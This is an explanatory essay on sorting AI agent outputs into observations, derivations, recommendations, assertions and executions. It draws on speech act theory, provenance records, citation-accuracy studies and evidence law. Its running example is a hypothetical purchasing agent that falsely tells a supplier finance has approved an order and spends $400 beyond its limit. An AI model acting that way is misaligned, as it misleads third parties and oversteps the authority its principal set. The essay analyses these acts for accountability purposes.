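# Classifying AI Agent Outputs as Observation, Recommendation, Assertion or Execution

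## What it means to classify an agent's outputs

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that calls tools and acts over several steps to complete a task. The term "agent" does not imply any legal status. In one run, an agent may look something up, draw a conclusion, give advice, tell an outsider something and spend money, usually describing all of these in the same even tone. One way to distinguish these acts would be to label each output by adding a field to the record or message that states which kind of act it is.

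The simplest scheme has four labels. An observation reports what a source or tool returned, with nothing added. A recommendation proposes a course of action and leaves the decision to someone else. An assertion presents a statement as true, so that someone has to answer for it if it proves false. An execution itself changes something outside the conversation, for example by making a payment, deleting data or accepting an offer. The scheme matters mostly to the person or organisation the agent works for, who may have to answer for its outputs. "Principal" is a convenient name for that party, although lawyers dispute whether the law of agency, where the term comes from, applies to software.

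### Six outputs from a purchasing agent

Suppose a firm uses an agent to keep its warehouse stocked. In one run the agent does the following:

1. It reads that 120 units are in stock.
2. It works out that at 15 sales a day the stock lasts 8 days, while delivery takes 10.
3. It advises its manager to order 450 units.
4. It tells the supplier "finance has approved this order".
5. It places the order at $12 a unit, $5,400 in all, though its limit is $5,000.
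6. It writes to the supplier "we will pay within 30 days".

Any of these can be wrong, and the person to ask about the error differs for each. If the shelves really hold 90 units, the fault probably lies with whoever keeps the stock records, unless the software misread a correct figure. The 8-day forecast can fail even when the count is right, because 15 a day might be the average of a quiet month. In that case, the person to ask is whoever chose the method or left the choice to the agent. A manager who follows the advice would ordinarily answer for that decision, but can fairly complain if the forecast that came with the advice was bad.

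The sentence about finance has a different reader, the supplier, which cannot check the firm's internal approvals. The supplier is a third party, meaning anyone outside the principal's organisation who receives or relies on an output. If nobody in finance approved anything, the supplier will hold the firm responsible. The order is neither true nor false. It exceeds the agent's limit by $400 (416 units would have stayed within it), and whether the firm owes the money is a question of law. The promise to pay may have nothing wrong with it when the agent writes it, but it fails if nobody has paid a month later.

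### What the log holds

Whether someone can classify an agent's outputs afterwards from its log depends on how the agent works. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's Michael Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The program combines the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final response or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting its output. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for agents built on the company's Claude models, where a single response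 may contain both text and tool requests.

The resulting record has few kinds of entry. Bolin's examples contain messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", along with the model's reasoning, function calls and their outputs. In Anthropic's kit, the message type shows which stage of the loop an entry came from, and a tool's result arrives in the same type of message as a person's input.

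In that format, looking up the stock and placing the order are each recorded as a function call followed by its output. Each message to the supplier very likely is too, since the agent has to send it through an e-mail or messaging tool. The claim about finance and the promise to pay would then both appear in the log as text passed to the same tool. The division that gave 8 days may appear only in the reasoning, which Codex keeps as a summary plus an encrypted item, or only as a premise of the advice. Anthropic's kit lets developers mark a tool as read-only, mainly so that such tools can run in parallel. This separates lookups from changes, but it does not separate a statement from a promise when both are sent by e-mail.

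Li, Li and Cheng (2026) point out in *Canonical Procedural Actions* that a trace records who spoke, which tool the agent called and what came back, but not what function each event served in the task. One of their examples is the reply "Blue is available; would you like me to make that change?", which presents an option and also asks for permission to act. To try to fill this gap for retail customer service, they drew up a codebook of 24 functions and had two separate runs of a language model apply it to 32 traces. The overlap between the runs was 0.982, where 1 would be complete overlap.

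Simple rules based on the tool called reproduced almost all the labels on tool calls (0.997), so the ordinary log was nearly enough to classify them. For the agent's messages, the labels from the two runs overlapped at 0.971, and at 0.816 for the label with the lowest overlap. As Li and colleagues stress, these figures measure repeatability, not correctness, because two runs can make the same mistake and no human annotator supplied reference labels. The retail tools are also an easy case because each has one narrow job, whereas a general e-mail tool can be used for almost any kind of act.

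### Saying something, and doing something in saying it

Philosophers have terms for what the log leaves out. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin distinguished three things a speaker does. The locutionary act is uttering a sentence with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying it, such as informing, ordering, warning or undertaking. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as convincing or deterring someone. Austin offers a rough test for telling the last two apart: a speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that…", but can't convince someone by saying "I convince you that…". Philosophers now commonly use "speech act" for the illocutionary act, and "force" for the kind of speech act an utterance is, as distinct from its content.

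In the sentence about finance, the locution is the words themselves, referring to a particular department and order. In writing them, the agent assures the supplier that the order has clearance, and by writing them it may get the supplier to ship. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the same analysis to a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. On this account, to assert something is to present oneself as in a position to know it, and the user relies on that.

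Austin counts the commitment a speaker takes on by promising as part of the illocutionary act, not as one of its effects. If an agent's promise to a supplier that "we will pay within 30 days" commits anyone, it does so when the agent makes it, whether or not the supplier changes its behaviour. An investigator who looks only at shipments and invoices could therefore miss the commitment.

The wording of an output does not by itself determine its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. An agent's "450 units should cover the month" could likewise be a forecast or advice. The same ambiguity arises when agents write to each other in plain language. In an example from *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a buyer's agent sends a shop's agent the message "Find out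 how much item 66A costs!" The receiving agent has to recognise a request from the wording, because the message has no field that marks it as one.

Authority also matters. A passer-by who announces a new name for a ship has not named it, and Austin calls such an act a misfire. An order above the agent's spending limit seems to fail in a similar way, though it may still be legally valid.

### Searle's five classes

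In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle sorted speech acts into five classes and wrote each act as F(p), where F is the force and p the propositional content. The force can vary while the content stays the same. Suppose p is that the firm orders 450 units. The agent can recommend the order to the manager, promise it to the supplier, report it to finance afterwards, or place it. Because all four outputs share the same content, a search of the log for "450 units" would return them all.

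His second tool is direction of fit, which he explains with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops in a supermarket from a list his wife gave him, while a detective writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical, but the detective had to make the words match the world, whereas the shopper had to make the world match the words. If the man took pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct a list that says "bacon" by changing it to "pork chops", but the shopper can't fix his mistake by editing his list. The purchasing agent's errors divide in the same way. Changing the number corrects a wrong stock count, but a missed payment still has to be made, however the promise to pay is reworded.

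Searle classifies speech acts by their point, their direction of fit and the state of mind they express. He called the class of statements "representatives". The table uses the later name, "assertives", as does Saarland University's *Searle's Classification of Speech Acts*. In Searle's symbols, the first sign marks the point, the arrow shows the direction of fit (down means the words match the world) and the next letter gives the state of mind, with ∅ where there is none. S is the speaker, H is the hearer and A is an action.

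| Class | Point | Direction of fit | Symbols | In the purchasing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | Commit the speaker to something's being the case | Words to world | ⊢ ↓ B(p) | The stock count, the 8-day forecast, "finance has approved this order" |
| Directives | Try to get the hearer to do something | World to words | ! ↑ W(H does A) | The advice to order 450 units |
| Commissives | Commit the speaker to a future action | World to words | C ↑ I(S does A) | "We will pay within 30 days" |
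| Expressives | Express a feeling or attitude about something | None | E ∅ (P)(S/H + property) | None |
| Declarations | Make something the case by declaring it | Both | D ↕ ∅ (p) | Placing the order, in part |

Some of these placements need qualifying. Reading the stock level and working out the 8 days are not speech acts in themselves. Searle points out that a person can estimate, diagnose or conclude without saying anything, so these two outputs become assertives only once the agent reports them to someone. "Advise" is ambiguous: "I advise you to leave" is a directive, but "Passengers are hereby advised that the train will be late" is an assertive.

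The order is the hardest to classify. It is a directive because it requests delivery, and a commissive because it commits the firm to paying a price. If the firm's and the supplier's rules give it effect as a purchase, it is also a declaration. Searle allows for such mixtures (promulgating a law is both a declaration and a directive), and he adds that declarations, except those about language itself, need an institution and a speaker with the right position in it. An authorised finance officer can therefore approve the order by writing "approved", while the purchasing agent's statement that finance has approved it is only a report and can be false.

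*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used these classes to sort messages from language-model agents playing Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to deceive the crew. Most messages were directives, and impostors used slightly more representatives than crew members did. The paper predicted few promises, arguing that a promise binds nobody in a simulation. That reasoning does not apply to a promise made to a supplier who is waiting for $5,400.

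### Why the four labels are not Searle's classes

The four labels divide outputs differently from this taxonomy. Searle puts the stock count, the forecast and the claim about finance in one class, since all three commit the speaker to something being true. "Conclude" and "deduce" belong to that class too, though they also relate the statement to other statements. The labels split the class by where a statement comes from. The count came from a tool, while the agent itself put forward the claim about finance. The forecast is not a pure observation, because the agent added a calculation, so it needs a further name. It is a derivation, a conclusion that the agent worked out from observations by calculation, summary or inference. The split seems sensible for accountability, because an investigator wants to know early whether to check the stock records, the arithmetic or the finance department's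 inbox, and Searle's single class does not distinguish these cases.

The other labels match his classes only loosely. Recommendations are just one kind of directive, along with orders and requests. Executions include actions that are not speech acts, such as deleting a file.

None of the four labels fits the promise to pay. Calling it an assertion would treat it as a forecast of the firm's behaviour, which the agent could later correct with a new forecast. Calling it an execution would suggest that a payment has already happened. An agent may also promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) starts from the principle that a promise is defective when the speaker cannot perform the act, and applies it to agents, whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. For example, a purchasing agent's promise to pay would be defective if the agent had no access to the payment system.

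Searle's main complaint about Austin's earlier list of classes was that it followed no consistent principle, so a great many verbs fell into two categories at once. The four labels are open to the same complaint because an observation is defined by its source, a recommendation by who decides, an assertion by answerability and an execution by its effect. If the agent passes the stock count on to the supplier, that output is both an observation and an assertion. This overlap does not necessarily invalidate the scheme, but it suggests that a label field should be able to hold more than one value, much as Li and colleagues allow several functions for a single message.

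### Accountability and auditability

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability from auditability, both of which a better record might serve. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct what happened. They hold that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

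They also show that a log needs the right fields, however many events it contains. If every relevant entry lacks a piece of information needed to check a rule mechanically, whether the rule was kept or broken is undecidable. A program can check the purchasing agent's spending limit without any label, by comparing $5,400 with $5,000. But to check a rule that the agent must not promise payment terms to suppliers, a person or another model has to read the messages and judge, unless some field marks an output as a promise.

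However, being able to audit an agent's actions does not settle who is accountable for them. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) calls for a clear causal chain from human delegation through the agent's planning to its final action, and Nian and colleagues also want the record to preserve the path from user to agent to tool to outside service. A complete chain might establish that nobody ever asked finance and that the model wrote the sentence about approval unprompted. But to decide whether the manager, the firm or the software's vendor should bear the supplier's loss, someone has to apply a rule from outside the log, such as a contract, a company policy or the law of attribution, which determines when an act counts as the act of a particular person.

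## Observation and derivation: what the agent found and what it worked out

An output is an observation if someone can check it, word for word or value for value, against what a tool or source returned. The purchasing agent's stock count passes this test if the agent reported 120 and the inventory tool returned 120. The count may still be wrong, because the test compares the report with the tool's response, not with the actual stock. Nobody can apply the test unless the tool's response was saved.

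An agent can copy a number correctly but misinterpret what it measures. Suppose the tool returned 120 in a field named "on_hand", and this figure includes 40 units already reserved for customers. "The on_hand field reads 120" is an observation. "We have 120 units to sell" is a misinterpretation, because it counts the reserved units as available. It is safest to report the source, field and time along with the value.

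Anything that needs a step beyond observation is a derivation, and someone checking it needs the inputs, the method and the assumptions. For the 8-day forecast, the inputs are 120 units and 15 sales a day, the method is division, and the assumptions are that sales hold steady and that the firm can sell every unit. If the stock runs out after 6 days, the shelves may have held only 90 units (90 ÷ 15 = 6), or customers may have bought 20 a day (120 ÷ 20 = 6). An investigator needs the recorded inputs to tell a bad stock record from a bad assumption about sales.

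A conclusion is still a derivation when a tool does the calculation. If a forecasting tool returns 8, "the tool returned 8" is an observation, but "the stock will last 8 days" is a derivation, because the agent, or whoever set it up, chose which numbers to send and decided to rely on the answer.

### Hard cases

The table applies the test to six other outputs the purchasing agent might produce and separates errors in the source from errors the agent introduces.

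| Output | Kind | Error in the source | Error by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "usually ships within 10 days" becomes "arrives in 10 days" | Derivation | The supplier is slower than its page suggests | Dropping "usually" and confusing shipping with arrival |
| Summary: "5% off orders over 400 units", without the condition that the buyer pays in advance | Derivation | The published terms are wrong | Leaving out the condition |
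| Exact quotation of a $12 price from a page that is a year out of date | Observation | The old price | None in the copying, though perhaps in the choice of page |
| Conversion: 10 boxes become 120 units | Derivation | The box count is wrong | Using the wrong number of units per box |
| "I found no record of finance's approval" | Observation, if the search ran and returned nothing | The approval exists but nobody filed it | Searching the wrong folder or order number |
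| A statement copied from another model's summary of a web page | Observation of the summary, not of the page | The other model misread the page | Presenting the statement as if it came from the page |

A program cannot check a paraphrase by comparing strings, because someone has to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. Classifying a paraphrase as a derivation doesn't imply that it is wrong. If the agent quotes the original beside the paraphrase, a reader can compare them in seconds.

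The observation test detects changes and additions but not omissions. If the agent copies the sentence about the discount exactly but omits the next one, which contains the condition, every word it wrote passes the test and the manager still misunderstands the terms. An exact quotation is therefore an observation only of the quoted sentence. The claim that this sentence gives the supplier's terms is a derivation, because the agent chose which sentence to quote.

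The label "observation" means only that the agent copied the outdated $12 price correctly from the page, but readers may take it to mean that the price was verified. The dates of the page and the search would be more useful to the manager in deciding whether to trust the price.

Exempting unit conversions would gain little, because keeping the original figure next to the converted one takes almost no effort. Some conversions are fixed, such as 2.54 centimetres to an inch, but converting boxes to units depends on the pack size, and converting dollars to euros depends on a rate and a date.

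"I found no record" is an observation when the agent states which system it searched, which terms it used, and that the search returned nothing. "Finance has not approved this order" is an inference from that result, and it depends on the system holding every approval and the agent having permission to see them all. If a search fails, for example by timing out, an agent that reports it as empty has misreported what the tool returned.

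The last case will probably become common, since agents increasingly retrieve text that another model wrote. An accurate copy establishes only that the other model produced those words. Anyone checking the claim also needs the original page, so the record has to include more than the immediate source.

### Recording where a statement came from

Provenance models are data formats for this kind of record. One of the main general-purpose ones is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards, published in 2013. It separates entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a file, a web page or a figure. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. With PROV's own names for the relations,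 the record of the 8-day forecast might run:

- the division `used` the stock count and the sales average;
- the forecast `wasGeneratedBy` the division;
- the forecast `wasDerivedFrom` the stock count and the sales average;
- the division `wasAssociatedWith` the purchasing agent;
- the purchasing agent `actedOnBehalfOf` the firm.

The separation helps when text comes from another model. The summary of the web page becomes a separate entity with its own activity and software agent, which may act for a different company. An investigator can then check each link for the error. PROV also lets an association refer to a plan, so the record can include the steps the agent was supposed to follow.

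However, PROV uses "derivation" more broadly. It treats quotation as one kind of derivation, because the quoted text comes from an earlier entity. A developer who wanted to separate exact copies from conclusions would have to mark quotations explicitly. A PROV record can also be valid when the agent's reasoning is wrong. The forecast would have the same links to its inputs if the agent had miscalculated 120 divided by 15 as 9.

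### How often sources fail to support what models write

A citation in an AI-written report is a provenance record that links a statement to a source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes failures of existence, where the source doesn't exist, from failures of faithfulness, where the source exists but doesn't support the statement.

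*OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, checked whether the records agents cited existed and whether they supported the agents' claims. Almost every record existed. A language model read each record's title and abstract and judged that it did not support the claim in 15.9% of cases and supported it only partly in another 28.1%. The 15.9% figure could have been too high, because abstracts can omit what the full paper contains, but a second check of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%. An automatic check that each reference exists would have missed nearly all of these failures.

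*DeepTRACE* (2025) gives an exact definition of citation accuracy. It uses two tables of zeros and ones, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. Table C has a 1 wherever a statement cites a source, and table F has a 1 wherever a source in fact supports a statement. Multiplying the tables entry by entry (⊙) leaves a 1 only where a citation is both present and correct:

Citation accuracy = Σ(C ⊙ F) / ΣC

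Citation thoroughness = Σ(C ⊙ F) / ΣF

In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, so its accuracy is 4/7. The sources could have supported ten correct citations, so its thoroughness is 4/10. Measuring thoroughness is useful because an answer can score well on accuracy by citing very little.

Reported citation accuracy varies with the system and the task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites results from DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the AI search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that systems got worse, and newer models may well do better on both.

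More searching does not necessarily make an agent's report more accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked citations in research reports from 14 models to see whether the links worked, the pages were relevant and the stated facts were accurate. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy scored lowest for every provider. It also fell as the models searched more deeply, while the other two scores stayed stable. The paper attributes the decline to information overload.

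These studies needed a judge because research agents mostly write derivations. If an agent marked a sentence as an observation and stored the passage it came from, a simple program could check the sentence against the passage without judging its meaning. The mark would be most useful for figures, dates and quotations, which can be matched exactly, and much less useful for a summary of a clinical trial.

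### Machine output and hearsay

American courts have had to decide whose statement it is when a machine produces evidence. The rule against hearsay bars out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, partly because the other side can't cross-examine someone who isn't in court.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, Judge Alex Kozinski (2015), writing for a federal appeals court, applied the rule to a pin on a digital map. Border Patrol agents had arrested a man at night near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States. He testified that he was still in Mexico when they arrested him. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest with a handheld GPS device, and the prosecution introduced a Google Earth satellite image with a pin at those coordinates, clearly north of the border. The defence objected that both the image and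 the pin were hearsay.

The court held that the satellite image, like a photograph, asserts nothing. The pin was harder, because a labelled marker does assert that something is at that spot. Had a person placed and labelled it by hand, it would have been hearsay, much like an X on a paper map with the words "hidden treasure". But the rule defines a statement as a *person's* assertion, and here the program had worked out where the pin should go. The court therefore held that the pin was not hearsay, in line with five other federal appeals courts that had ruled on machine statements. (Kozinski wrote that the program "makes the relevant assertion", though whether software can vouch for a claim is a separate question.)

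Nothing in the trial record showed whether a person or the program had placed the pin. The judges settled this by typing the coordinates into Google Earth and getting an identical pin. This worked because they had the coordinates and the program plots them in the same place every time. A language model may answer the same question differently on a second run, so an investigator trying to learn how an agent reached a figure may have only the log from the original run.

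The court also distinguished errors in the input from errors in the processing. If the Border Patrol agent had written down the wrong coordinates, Google Earth would have plotted the wrong place even though it was working correctly, and the defence was able to cross-examine her about that. Malfunction and tampering fall under the rules of authentication, which require the party offering the evidence to show that the machine is reliable and its inputs accurate. The defendant had objected only on hearsay grounds, so the court did not have to assess Google Earth's reliability under those rules.

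Hearsay law thus distinguishes what people say from what machines produce. It treated the satellite image and the pin the same way, although the pin required a further step, from coordinates to a place on the map.

### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would come closer to distinguishing observation from derivation. Under the existing Rule 702, expert witnesses must show that their methods, including any AI they used, are reliable. Judge Jesse Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 would not clearly apply if a party presented software's conclusion through a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

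The committee's May 2026 draft covers AI output that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to establish that the output:

- helps the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The other side would also have to get reasonable notice.

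The draft's explanatory note suggests that courts consider whether the inputs were sufficient, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. These are largely the things needed to check any derivation, plus a track record.

The drafters have had trouble describing what the rule should cover. An early version, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, applied to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted "basic scientific instruments". Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her wording nearly defines derivation, and would presumably leave out a plain satellite image. The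 May draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for instruments. Either way, the rule would reach only derivations that would normally need an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The rule would not cover simple arithmetic, such as dividing 120 by 15, because that doesn't need an expert.

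As of December 2026 the rule is only a proposal, and its prospects look poor. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided to consult technology experts before seeking the new round of comment that the revision would need. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee met again on October 15, and Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, for which the committee has a separate draft rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

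In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He would close the gap differently, by widening the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing hearsay framework to decide which ones to admit. Furman's report takes nearly the opposite view, that hearsay is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That objection has force, but Bellin's proposal doesn't depend on questioning the software, since hearsay law already admits some statements by people who never appear in court. His example also shows why the distinction between observation and derivation matters to a jury, because the officer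 can truthfully report what ChatGPT wrote without knowing whether the conclusion is sound.

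## Assertion: whether an AI system can vouch for a claim, and who does

When the purchasing agent tells the supplier, "finance has approved this order", calling that message an assertion implies that somebody is accountable for it. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent itself could be accountable. If it can't, either the firm makes the assertion through the agent, or nobody makes it and the supplier has relied on a sentence for which nobody is accountable.

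### What asserting requires of a speaker

Many philosophers define assertion by the commitment a speaker takes on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains, C. S. Peirce thought that asserters become liable to social or moral penalties if what they say is false and they have no good excuse. For Robert Brandom, an asserter takes on a duty to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and authorises the hearer to claim whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane adds that a speaker can escape this duty only by referring the challenge to someone whose word they relied on or by withdrawing the claim.

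If the supplier asks "How do you know?", whoever made the assertion should be able to give an approval number or refer the question to a named person in finance. The supplier may also tell its own credit department that the order has been cleared. A speaker therefore needs to be able to give reasons for a claim and retract it. On Peirce's version, it must also be possible to penalize the speaker.

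Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. His critics propose truth, justification or belief in place of knowledge. The choice matters when an agent has good reasons for a false claim or makes a true claim by luck.

| Assert something only if… | A fault makes the approval system show "approved", and the agent passes this on | The agent makes the approval up, but finance has in fact approved |
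|---|---|---|
| you know it | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| it is true | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
| you have good reason to believe it | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |
| you believe it | Depends on whether agents have beliefs | Depends on whether agents have beliefs |

Experiments on ordinary speakers have given conflicting results. In a 2013 study by Turri, a woman called Maria wrongly believes that she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one. Most participants said that she should not tell a guest she has one, which supports the view that an assertion must be true or known to be true. When later experimenters asked whether such a statement was permissible or appropriate, most participants accepted false statements that the speaker had good reason to believe. Marsili and Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which can refer to what would serve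 Maria's aims or to what she is obliged to do. According to the encyclopedia, the latest studies favour the view that an assertion need only be justified, though more research is expected. If that is right, an agent that faithfully repeats a false entry has done nothing improper, but someone still has to correct the statement.

Robert Stalnaker's model asks least of the speaker. The parties to a conversation have a common ground, which consists of the propositions they treat as settled. Let C be the set of possible worlds in which all those propositions are true, and P the set of worlds in which the new claim is true. If the hearer accepts the claim, the new set is:

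C′ = C ∩ P

Before the message, C includes worlds where finance approved the order and worlds where it did not. The message removes the worlds without an approval, and a later message such as "since the order is cleared, please ship today" presupposes the approval. Stalnaker requires the claim to be true in some but not all of the worlds in C, because asserting what both sides already accept would leave C unchanged.

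But supposing something for the sake of argument changes C in the same way, so the model doesn't distinguish assertion from supposition. It also doesn't determine who must put things right if finance never approved. The commitment theories are more useful for accountability because they specify what the supplier can demand.

### The case for and against AI assertion

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think both sides of the debate have a strong case. In favor of the view that chatbots can assert, developers tune them to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Chatbots also appear to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending. People who complain about "hallucinations" assume they do, since they object to a false answer but not to a false sentence in a short story. When users challenge a chatbot, it will usually defend, explain or retract what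 it wrote, which is much of what Brandom requires for assertion.

On the other side, asserting seems to require understanding, beliefs and intentions. Ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand have not asserted anything. Classical theories also require the speaker to understand other minds. Paul Grice's analysis of meaning, for example, implies that a speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition.

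*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) builds on that requirement. It argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds is a kind of causal understanding, and that models therefore can't perform speech acts. The first premise looks weaker for an agent that runs commands and observes the results than for a model that has only read text.

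Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, base their objection on sanctions. With the details that Williams and Bayne report, the argument runs:

1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and those it deals with can sanction it.
2. A sanction requires that hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker.
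3. A model trained only to predict text fails the requirement about function, though fine-tuning for correctness may fix that.
4. Users do keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgments.
5. However, a chatbot has no interests, so losing credibility isn't bad for it.
6. Nobody can therefore sanction a chatbot, and it can't assert.

They defend the requirement that an asserter have interests with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its record, but it would be odd to say that anyone had punished it or that it had asserted the temperature. They suggest that having interests would probably require consciousness, or at least caring about something.

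The systems they discuss by name, LaMDA and Sparrow, are several years old, but better answers from newer models don't settle the matter, because the argument is not about accuracy. There is slightly more reason to ascribe interests to an agent that pursues a goal over many steps, since losing a supplier's trust makes the goal harder to reach. But a chess program also has a goal that opponents obstruct, and few people would say that losing is bad for it.

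Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't give their word:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the hearer's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. They are therefore incapable of cooperative speech.
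4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. Present-day language models therefore can't assert.

Premise 2 is surprising at first, because developers train chatbots to respond to what users want. Almotahari supports it with the moral claim that anyone who receives respect in a joint activity that depends on cooperation owes it in return. If chatbots had discursive respect, users would owe them respect, and Almotahari holds that users owe them none. Someone who thinks a useful disposition can exist without moral standing will not accept this. Almotahari replies that such a disposition would lack what makes respect important.

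He also discusses a rival argument that an airport loudspeaker announcement gives travellers the same knowledge whether an employee or a computer produces it, so there is no reason to call only the employee's announcement an assertion. One possibility he mentions is that people learn from a model as they learn from a reliable clock, by treating its output as an indicator and not by taking its word. That fits a stock count that the firm has checked many times. It would be little help to a supplier that is dealing with the agent for the first time and has no evidence of its reliability.

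### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne argue that the capacity to assert comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has some of what asserting requires, but perhaps only a partial grasp of the words and of other people's minds. They call this proto-assertion, and they think chatbots do something similar, though with a different mix of abilities.

Williams and Bayne draw part of their evidence from research on the internal activity of models. In two of Meta's LLaMA models, Marks and Tegmark found directions of internal activity that tracked whether an input was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots probably have states somewhat like beliefs that affect what they write. They answer the thermometer example by pointing out that a thermometer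 can't explain its readings, change its mode of speech or understand anything.

The philosophers Green and Michel object that one cannot partly perform a speech act, just as a bet is either on or off. Williams and Bayne's account of how children learn to speak seems more plausible than a sudden change from silence to full assertion. But it doesn't help the supplier much, because even if the agent half-asserted that finance approved the order, the supplier still needs to know whom to ask for proof.

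### Speaking through a proxy

Many writers look for a person who is responsible for what a machine says. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, proposed that law or convention could assign responsibility for artificial speech to someone else, so that the machine speaks as a proxy. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is the one making the request, even though his daughter says the words. Nickel allows that in some cases nobody may be responsible.

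Green and Michel develop a similar view. In their example, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses what the system writes. Elsewhere they treat such systems as speaking on behalf of the engineers who designed them. The police example fits the purchasing agent better, because the firm chose to let the agent write to suppliers, while the model's engineers don't know about the order.

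Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious principal. A student who asks a general-purpose chatbot about Chad, for example, isn't hearing from anyone in particular. The objection is weaker here because the purchasing agent acts for a firm and writes about that firm's orders.

A second objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is harder to answer. Someone who reads out a script only conveys another person's assertion. A spokesperson who is free to choose the words also makes their own assertions about what the principal believes, and others can hold them to account for getting it wrong. An agent that composed "finance has approved this order" doesn't resemble the script reader, because nobody gave it the sentence. If it resembles the spokesperson, it needs the abilities that proxy accounts were meant not to require.

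A defender can reply that the firm can answer for a sentence it didn't compose. It might authorise the agent in advance to write to suppliers about stock, delivery dates and approvals. The sentence about finance then falls within what the firm agreed to stand behind, even though nobody there chose the words. The case is less clear if the firm allowed the agent to discuss only delivery dates, because the supplier can't see that restriction and the law has its own rules about what an outsider may assume.

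### Make-believe

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) starts from a common view in the philosophy of language that words mean something only if their producer has certain intentions, follows conventions or has the right connection to the world. By these standards, a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless. Mallory thinks people still use them sensibly by treating the chatbot as a character in a game of make-believe.

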